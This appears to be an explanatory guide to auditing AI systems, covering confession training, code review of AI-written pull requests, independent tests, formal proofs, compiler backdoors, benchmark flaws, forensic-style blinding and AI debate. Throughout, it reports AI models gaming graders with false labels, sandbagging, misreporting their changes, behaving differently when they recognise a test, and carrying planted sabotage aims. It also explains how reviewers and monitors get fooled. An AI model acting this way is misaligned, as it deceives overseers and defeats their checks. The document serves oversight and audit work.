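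An auditor can avoid much of this bias with little effort by copying the action into a new conversation and asking the model to rate it there. She should also be wary of a developer's claim that a model can monitor itself, because developers often test such monitors on a fixed set of examples written by other models or by people, where the bias is weak or absent. A monitor that does well on these examples may do much worse on its own actions. The experiments used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long, realistic jobs is unknown.

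### Training models to admit faults

Developers can try to change the motive directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 Thinking produced a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it had followed each one. A separate reward model scored the confession only on honesty, and its contents did not affect the main answer's score. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

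In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a weak grader. The model then wrote in its confession that the counts were wrong. As training against this weak grader continued, the grader became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess to it. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours cheating. In its confession, the model could lie, which might also work half the time, or it could point to the line of code where it cheated. If the grader accepts this evidence more than half the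 time, the honest confession earns more reward.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half the runs, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked about 9% of its misbehaviour. That would still be a good result, but the 4.4% figure comes from the developer's own small-scale trial.

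Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Better motives can't fix these failures, because the model lacks access to the fact it should report. Auditors are often looking for such mistakes.

Confessions can also be incomplete. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid some consequence, the model seemed to confess less fully after training than before. Barak and colleagues found that it mostly admitted to giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. They also warn that a model may honestly answer everything it is asked and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

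The argument that honesty is easier than lying works best for admissions, which come with evidence a grader can check. A report that nothing went wrong offers no such evidence. Verifying it is as hard as checking the original work, as a commenter objects in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*. If a more capable model learns which lies the grader will accept, training could reward those lies.

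Developers might also be tempted to use confessions to train away the behaviour that models confess to. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this could ruin confessions as a source of information, because the training would favour models that behave badly and keep quiet just as much as models that behave well and confess honestly.

### How to check a self-report

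A system's self-report is a useful lead when it includes specific claims the auditor can check. If the system says "I ran 212 tests at 14:10 and they all passed", she can look for the run and repeat it. A claim like "I was careful" is too vague to check. She should ask for specific claims and decide what would disprove them before she reads the system's explanation.

The auditor's evidence must also be independent of the system. If the agent can edit the log or choose what goes into it, the log is another self-report. A record kept by the computer that ran the tests is better, provided the agent could not alter it. Rerunning the tests is better still, although the tests may be poor, especially if the agent wrote them.

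An auditor also has to check some of the tasks in which the system reported no faults. Suppose an agent completes 500 tasks and reports faults in 40. The auditor investigates all 40 and confirms faults in 36, which makes the agent look candid. She then checks a random 60 of the other 460 tasks and finds faults in 3. At that rate, about 23 of the 460 are faulty, so the agent disclosed only about 36 of 59 faulty tasks, or 61%. Because the sample is small, the number of undisclosed faulty tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 64, and she may need to check more tasks before relying on the agent's reports of no faults.

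No log can confirm a claim such as "I have no hidden aims". Measurements of internal activity may help, but only if someone has shown that they differ between models known to have hidden aims and models known not to. Anthropic researchers trained a model to sabotage code. When it received ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud", while that of an unmodified model did not. Without this comparison, nobody could tell whether such words appear in every model that writes code. However, a planted aim may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

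An auditor can also compare a model's stated aims with its behaviour, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words and related ones, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is therefore weak support for its claim to be safe, and the auditor should also examine records of what it did in real use.

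## Checking code written by AI

Code is easier to check than a model's aims because an auditor can run it. But code usually enters a product through code review, which depends heavily on reading. The author submits a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code, and a colleague reads it and decides whether to merge it. An AI agent often supplies the explanation and tests along with the code, so most of the reviewer's evidence comes from the system she is checking.

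### From request to approval

Suppose a company has an app for paying restaurant bills, and a manager asks an agent to "split the bill equally between the people at the table". The agent's code divides the total by the number of people, rounds the result to the nearest penny and charges everyone that amount. The agent adds a short explanation and three tests, all of which pass. A reviewer then has to decide whether to merge the change.

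The reviewer starts with the request, which doesn't cover bills that won't divide evenly. The agent had to decide how to handle them, but she may not notice that there was a decision to make, because she sees the request next to a finished answer. Some reviewers don't check the code against the request at all. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated and shown with a prompt. Only 14 used the prompt, either to check the code against it or as background documentation.

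Then she reads the code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, notes that a programmer working without AI has to understand unfamiliar code before she can change it successfully. But when an AI-written change has already passed the automated checks, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, while mistakenly believing that she does. Spinellis bases this on general research into how badly people judge their own understanding, not on experiments with reviewers. Still, it could happen with the restaurant bill, because rounding to the nearest penny looks like something a careful programmer would do.

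The agent explains that it rounds each share so that everyone pays the same amount. This is true, but it directs the reviewer to the wrong question. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call this problem "rationale-anchored review". The reviewer reads the agent's reasons before or alongside the code, then confirms that the code does what the agent intended instead of evaluating it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be subject to this form of anchoring.

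A paper by Carlucci and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, analyses how a typical AI company might use coding agents internally. They reconstructed the company from public documents and looked for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a failure without anything breaking. This method produces a list of possible problems, and they say they have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice, or how strong the anchoring is.

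Explanations that clearly misdescribe the code seem to be uncommon. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. Most often, the agent claimed to have made changes that it had not made. Developers accepted 28% of these pull requests (about 115), compared with 80% of the others. They may have noticed many of the mismatches, but the code may also have been worse in other ways. The explanation of the bill-splitting code would not count as a mismatch, because it describes the faulty code correctly.

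The agent's three tests split £9.00 between three people, £10.00 between four, and £10.00 between three. In the last test, the agent set the expected result at £3.33 each, because it worked out the answer the same way it wrote the code. Three payments of £3.33 come to £9.99, so the restaurant is a penny short. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, calls the reviewer's mistake "oracle overreliance", which means accepting an AI-generated expected result without good support for it. It is one of 12 kinds of overreliance that Enoiu derived from theory rather than from observing testers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports some evidence that AI-written tests, even when they run and pass, are worse at finding faults than tests written by people.

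The reviewer has seen tidy code, an accurate explanation and three passing tests, but she may have to decide whether to merge the change before she has all the evidence. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI say they monitor coding agents after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after she has merged the change.

### How an agent's mistakes can become normal

If the reviewer approves the change, it becomes part of the code that the agent reads before its next task. Carlucci and colleagues call the long-term result "codebase saturation". Each merged change adds to what people and automated checks use to tell normal code from abnormal code. After some months, the tests, the documentation and reviewers' expectations increasingly reflect the agent's judgements. If the agent tends to make a certain kind of mistake, the tests that should catch it can end up containing it.

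Suppose the manager next asks for a way to split tips. The agent finds the existing function and rounds tips the same way. A reviewer who checks the new code against the old finds them consistent. Later, a programmer notices the missing penny and corrects the function, but the test that expects £3.33 now fails. Unless she works out the answer herself, she may conclude that her correction is wrong.

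All of this can happen without the agent having bad aims. It can only happen where agents write much of the code, as they already do at some companies.

### More changes than people can review

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure how well anyone checked the code.

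*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold.

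| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, human reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But the number with no human comments rose about fourfold, and the number with no human review at all rose about ninefold.

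A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. However, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while her silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers spreading the same attention over more work than like an improvement in the code.

The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and soon after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is somewhat reassuring, but a company only undoes a change if someone notices a problem, and the researchers point out that their measures miss many defects and incidents. The study also covered only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

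Automated code review is common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests written by agents and by people in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 58% of the agent-written ones and 53% of the human-written ones, while people alone had reviewed 8% and 25%, respectively. Some people may have read changes without leaving a comment, which the records would not show.

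### What reviewers catch

Automated review could free people to look for faults that the software misses. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by having 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted problems. A third of the reviews started from scratch, and a third started from a review by GPT-4. The rest started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted problem but presented as automated.

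| Starting point | Average number of problems reported | Planted problems found in a typical review | Different lines commented on across all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's code review reported more problems than developers who started without one, but the extra problems were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted problems, even though GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% of them on average. They added few planted problems to the ones GPT-4 had found, and mostly looked where it had looked. They kept 89% of its findings, saved no time and felt no more confident.

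Automated reviewers have improved since GPT-4, and the third group's results give some idea of what a much better one might do. Those developers kept almost everything in the complete review, so they caught nearly all the planted problems. But people who concentrate on what the software has found are unlikely to catch what it misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own comments.

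Automated comments can also waste time in ordinary work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 industry pull requests. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

People find it much easier to catch faults that show up as failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the automated checks fail, or had a fault that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faults that caused failures but often missed the others, even when highly confident. Some ran only general checks that provided no evidence of the fault, while others had evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

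Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that finding a made-up article among an AI's citations "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things, but a reviewer gets no such reminder when a fault passes every check.

Labelling code as AI-written might make people more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code in their experiment, so any difference came from the label. Practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they did not read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the label helped anyone find faults.

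More specific instructions seem to help more. In the experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed a change that contained a security hole, and they could see enough of the code to find it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that many missed the hole even though it was a well-known kind that is easy to detect, but a significant portion of those found it once told it was there. These developers had the skill but had not been looking for that kind of fault. An auditor rarely knows in advance that there is a hole, but she can at least look for particular kinds of fault instead of asking whether the code seems fine.

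Deliberate faults are even harder to detect. In a 2026 test with research code, neither leading AI models nor people using AI assistance could reliably tell which projects had been sabotaged.

### Tests the agent did not write

The reviewer can rely less on her own reading if someone else writes tests from the original request without seeing the agent's code, explanation or tests. For the restaurant bill, this tester might decide that the shares must add up to the total. The code fails this test when the tester splits £10.00 between three people, because the shares add up to £9.99.

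She found the fault by working out the answer in a different way, which did not require her to be a better programmer than the agent. If she had read the agent's tests first, she might have accepted £3.33 as the right answer. Having a second AI system write the tests might also work, unless it misunderstands the request in the same way.

A single example can miss a fault, so she can also have a computer generate many bills and check whether the code follows general rules, a method called property-based testing. Two rules would do here:

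- The shares add up to the bill.
- No one pays over a penny more than anyone else.

When three people split a bill, the agent's code breaks the first rule unless the number of pennies is a multiple of three, so it gets about two-thirds of bills wrong. The chance that none of ten random bills would reveal the fault is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The tester only needs to add up the shares the code produces, without working out the correct ones.

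Random inputs are much less useful for finding rare faults than common ones. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Testers can improve the odds by choosing unusual inputs, such as a restaurant bill of zero or a table with one diner, but they have to think of the right ones.

### Proving that code follows its rules

A formal proof can show mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification is a precise statement of what the program should do.

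Suppose the agent corrects its code. The new version takes a bill of T pennies and divides it among n people. Each person's basic share is q whole pennies, with r pennies left over, so

T = nq + r, where r is at least 0 and less than n

The code then charges r people q + 1 pennies and the other n − r people q pennies. Together they pay

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = T

The shares therefore always add up to the bill, whatever its size and however many people split it. No two shares ever differ by more than a penny, because each is either q or q + 1. The code now follows both rules.

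Proofs about real software are far longer, and people can make mistakes reading them. Programmers therefore write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to verify each step. An AI agent could write the proof too. A sound checker rejects invalid steps however fluent the agent is, so the agent is much less able to mislead people with a checked proof than with an explanation in English.

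Proofs can take a lot of work, though they may take less as AI systems write more of them. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which contains about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the work of developing the tools. It also relied on several assumptions, including that the compiler worked correctly.

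### From source code to a running program

A compiler translates the source code that people read into a binary, a file of instructions that a computer can run. Reviewers normally read only the source, so they would miss anything that someone added to the binary.

Reproducible builds make such tampering easier to detect. Developers remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several people can then compile the program on their own computers and check, with almost no judgement required, whether their files match the one the developer distributes. If they match, nobody altered the distributed file after compilation.

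But if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could exploit this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In outline, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
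2. He also makes it recognise its own source, so that whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both of these changes to the copy.
3. He compiles this version, installs the resulting binary, and removes both changes from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But whenever someone uses the corrupted compiler binary to compile the compiler's clean source, the new binary is corrupted too. Nobody could find the attack by reading either program's source.

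David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect this attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and developed it further in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose an auditor wants to check a compiler binary, A, against its supposed source, S. She first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. A corrupted compiler can pass this check too, so she also needs a second compiler, T, that someone else developed independently. She then takes three steps:

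1. She compiles S with T, which gives her a new compiler, X. Its file differs from A because T translates source code in its own way, but X should behave as S specifies.
2. She compiles S again, this time with X, which gives her another compiler, Y.
3. She compares Y with A, bit by bit.

If A corresponds to S, then A and X are two translations of the same source, so they should behave identically and produce identical results when each compiles S. Y should therefore match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, T would not have added them to X, so Y will lack them and differ from A.

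Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including the widely used GCC. T can have faults, as long as it does not contain the same attack. The auditor has to judge whether T is independent enough, and she would have less reason to think so if the same AI agent had worked on both compilers. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that produces slightly different files each time.

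A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so someone still has to check that the source is harmless.

### Deciding what the code should do

Someone also has to decide whether the specification matches what people wanted. The corrected bill-splitting code follows both rules, but neither rule covers who pays the extra penny. If the app always charges it to the first person on the list, whoever books the table may pay it every time. The manager might not consider this an equal split, even though the proof is valid.

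Proof and testing still make the reviewer's job easier, because two short rules are much simpler to judge than a program. She can also show the rules to the manager, who may not be able to read code but knows what the app should do. For larger programs, the specification can also be long and hard to judge.

Tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited two benchmarks based on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change a project's code to solve each problem, and tests it can't see determine whether it succeeded. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed sound.

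OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark), although three experts had approved every problem.

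In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so correct code that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

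These flaws cause false alarms. Tests that pass faulty code are usually a greater danger to an auditor, but this audit was unlikely to find many of them because OpenAI had selected problems that a model often failed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision, and 200 were judged broken. A separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken.

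The two reviews differed most over tests that were too lenient, which let faulty code pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since a faulty test can make its models look worse than they are. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that also found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

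Broken tasks can raise models' scores, too. The highest score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may have come from lenient tests, and others from models guessing what the tests required.

Models may also have memorized the answers. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or specific details of the problem description for some tasks. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the software's developers had introduced this setting in version 4.1, and the model added it because hidden tests would check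 for it.

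## Controlling what the auditor sees and when

In the restaurant example, the independent tester caught the missing penny partly because she had not seen the agent's explanation or its tests. An auditor can get the same advantage by controlling what she sees and when. She should not see irrelevant information that could bias her verdict, a practice researchers call blinding. She should see relevant information that could also bias her, such as the system's account of what it did, late or alongside the best case against it.

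### An order of work

In practice, an audit could run like this:

1. Before she sees any results, the auditor writes down what counts as a failure, how many items she will examine and when she will stop.
2. A colleague goes through the file and takes out what she doesn't need, such as the launch date and the developer's own verdict. He also holds back the system's explanation.
3. She examines the raw evidence, such as the original request, the code, the outputs and any logs that the system could not edit.
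4. She records a verdict on each item, and her confidence in it as a percentage.
5. She opens the system's explanation and any other arguments.
6. If she changes her mind, she adds a new entry with her reason and what she checked, and leaves the old entry in place.

An auditor who stops testing as soon as the results look good is more likely to pass an unsafe system, even if she judges every conversation correctly. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 2% of test conversations, and the limit is 1%. If she always reads 200 conversations and passes the chatbot when at most 2 are dangerous, she will wrongly pass it about 24% of the time. If she instead checks the running total after every 50 of the 200 and stops with a pass as soon as the rate is within the limit, she will wrongly pass it about 53% of the time.

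Recording the auditor's confidence before and after she reads an explanation reveals changes that a plain verdict would hide. If her confidence that an item is faulty falls from 90% to 55%, her verdict is still "faulty". Suppose her log shows that, after reading the explanations, she moved towards a pass on 40 items and away from it on 2. The explanations may have contained real information, or they may only have been persuasive. The log can't settle which, but a colleague can use it to find the 42 items and check them again.

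She could also be stricter and change a "fail" to a "pass" only if the explanation leads her to something she can confirm in the raw evidence. For example, if an agent says it deleted a temporary folder that it had created itself, the computer's log should show the agent creating that folder.

An auditor who talks to the system needs one more precaution, because she produces some of the evidence herself. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* describes how experimenters who know which group a participant belongs to can unintentionally influence that person's behaviour. An auditor who knows she is questioning her client's model rather than a competitor's might ask gentler questions. She can avoid this by writing the questions beforehand, or by having someone else ask them without knowing which model it is.

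### Where the procedure comes from

Forensic scientists developed this way of working after learning how easily knowledge of a suspect can affect an examiner's reading of the evidence. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, because examiners used Mayfield's prints to interpret the blurred one. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this finding was one reason the FBI's laboratory moved towards a "linear" approach, in which examiners analyse the print from the crime scene before they look at a suspect's.

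*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a similar order for DNA. A sample from a crime scene may be degraded or mix several people's DNA, so the analyst often has to decide whether a faint signal is real. If she already knows that the suspect's DNA would produce that signal, she is more likely to count it as real. Under the proposed procedure, she first interprets the sample by itself and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population. She sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test and keeps other details from her.

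The later version, linear sequential unmasking, dates from *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). It lets examiners revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material, but according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method limits which changes they may make and requires them to document each one.

### How good the evidence is

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias had an effect in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. The studies vary in quality, and the early ones led to a useful debate.

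In a 1984 study, 12 people trained in handwriting analysis examined three forged cheques. Six of them received incriminating information and handwriting from a single suspect, and four of these wrongly concluded that he had signed the cheques. The other six received no such information and handwriting from three suspects, and all six correctly cleared everyone. The difference is large for such small groups, but the extra suspects may have helped as much as the blinding did, since an examiner with only one suspect can easily guess what answer people expect.

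In another experiment, six fingerprint experts re-examined prints they had judged before, and some of the prints came with misleading information about the case. Krane and colleagues count 6 changed conclusions out of 48 (12.5%), five of them away from a match. But Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. The experiment is too small to show how many of the six changes came from the misleading information and how many would have happened anyway.

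Brent Ostrum, a document examiner for the Canadian border agency, objected to the 2008 proposal partly because several of the studies behind it had used students, and one with 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. He wanted more research before laboratories changed their methods. Krane and colleagues replied that the general tendency toward bias was among the best-established findings in psychology, that their procedure cost almost nothing, and that anyone who thought forensic experts were immune should have to prove it.

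Experiments that assign the misleading information at random are more convincing. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes one that closely resembles an AI audit. Fingerprint examiners often work from a list of possible matches that a computer has ranked by similarity. When researchers secretly shuffled the list, examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

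Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three possible matches from a facial recognition program, none of them correct. Each match came with a randomly assigned confidence score. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.21) than the one with the lowest (3.20). But when they had to say who the robber was, they chose the three faces about equally often. In a parallel task, information about a person's past did affect decisions, and participants most often picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes.

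There is much less evidence that unmasking in sequence improves verdicts. Another critic, the biologist Jeffrey Wells, warned in reply to the 2008 letter that if laboratories adopted the procedure without first measuring the problem, nobody would know whether it had helped. An auditor who uses it relies mainly on the evidence that context and order can mislead, and on the fact that controlling them takes little effort.

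### What blinding can cost

Withholding information from the auditor does little harm only if the colleague who prepares the audit file removes the right things. Suppose a test team puts a dummy file called "passwords" in a folder and tells an agent to list the contents of every file there. An auditor who sees in the log that the agent opened "passwords", but doesn't know about the setup, will raise a false alarm.

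Thompson gives a test, which he takes from a US national commission, for telling useful context from the harmful kind. Let E be what the auditor observes and C a piece of context. Adapted to an audit, C is relevant to her task if

p(E | faulty, C) ≠ p(E | faulty) or p(E | sound, C) ≠ p(E | sound)

C is relevant if it changes how likely the auditor would be to see this evidence from a faulty system or from a sound one. The instruction to list every file is relevant because a sound agent that had received it would also open the file. The launch date is not, since it wouldn't change what either kind of agent would do.

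It is hard to decide whether an auditor should see facts that make a fault less likely but don't help to interpret the evidence, such as clean results from the developer's own tests. An auditor who only wants to be right should take these facts into account. But Thompson points out that doing so can make an examiner more accurate while making the people who rely on her less accurate, because they count the same evidence twice.

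Suppose a client puts the odds of a serious fault at 1 to 4. The developer's tests come out clean, which is three times as likely for a sound system as for a faulty one, so the odds fall to 1 to 12. Then an auditor who hasn't seen those tests also passes the system. If she catches 70% of faults, wrongly flags 10% of sound systems and doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the developer, her pass lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a 2.7% chance of a fault. Now suppose she had seen the clean results and they made her more lenient, so she caught only 35% of faults and wrongly flagged 1.5% of sound systems. Her pass would then lower the odds only to about 1 to 18, a 5.2% chance, but the client, who can't tell that she was more lenient, would still believe it was 2.7%.

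Even a small shift in an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can make the match much weaker evidence. In Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners, which he fitted to a large study of their accuracy, a declared match is about 500 times as likely when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. If the examiner lowers her threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio falls to about 250.

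Even if an auditor thinks nearly all the systems she sees are sound, she would do better to report what the evidence shows, and let the client combine it with everything else, than to be lenient. The argument for leniency is that when Thompson assumed that 90% of suspects were guilty, a lower threshold improved the overall balance of verdicts, even counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. But a lenient auditor would be relying on information that the developer selected for her, and her client wouldn't know she had done so.

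It can also be hard to decide what order to show the evidence in. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method from comparing samples to expert decisions in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) summarises the extended method as starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. These criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony, given a video of the interview, a transcript and a statement by the suspect. About a third would have read the transcript, then watched the video, then read the suspect's statement. Slightly fewer would have watched the video first. Those who started with the video thought it was the most accurate record, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them.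 An auditor faces much the same choice when deciding whether to look first at a recording of an agent's whole session or at a bare list of its commands.

An early verdict can also bias the auditor. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts influenced their final ones. An auditor who writes "sound, 85%" on Monday may be reluctant to write "faulty" on Wednesday. The procedure therefore protects her from the system's explanation partly by making her more attached to her first impression. This is worthwhile if the raw evidence is informative, but not if she has to guess, so she should be able to record "can't tell yet".

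### Hearing both sides

The auditor has to hear some arguments, because the raw evidence may be too long or technical for her to interpret alone. She can at least hear arguments from both sides. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, two opposing arguments seemed to help people catch a model's wrong answers, though the result needs to be replicated.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a protocol in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

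Debate could also let a judge settle questions that are too big for her to check. Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of these on two more, and so on for ten levels, with 1,024 claims at the bottom. If the debaters disagree about the top claim, they must disagree about at least one of the two below it, and the critic picks that one. After ten choices they reach a single bottom claim, which the judge can check herself. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could decide any problem in the class PSPACE. If she read only one side's proof, she could decide only problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

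Researchers have tested debate with imperfect debaters and judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But those judges had little information beyond the debate and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real, while an auditor can usually see the evidence herself. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that debate beat advice from a single model across their tasks. Debate also beat the judge working alone when only the debaters had the source text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

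An auditor may also have made up her mind before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested people with strong views about COVID-19, who judged factual claims after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate overall. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs, but only about 5 for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

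Debaters may also tailor their positions to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models tended to choose the position they thought the judge would favour over the one they had previously endorsed. It also found that whoever spoke second had an advantage. An auditor should therefore hide her initial verdict from the debaters, assign them their sides, and run the debate again with the order reversed.

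Debate can fail badly when one side hides a flaw in an argument too long to check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose a debater defends a system with an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain. If the steps are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. But an honest opponent has to name the faulty step. Whichever one she picks will almost certainly be correct, and the judge will think she has lost. She may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show which step is wrong.

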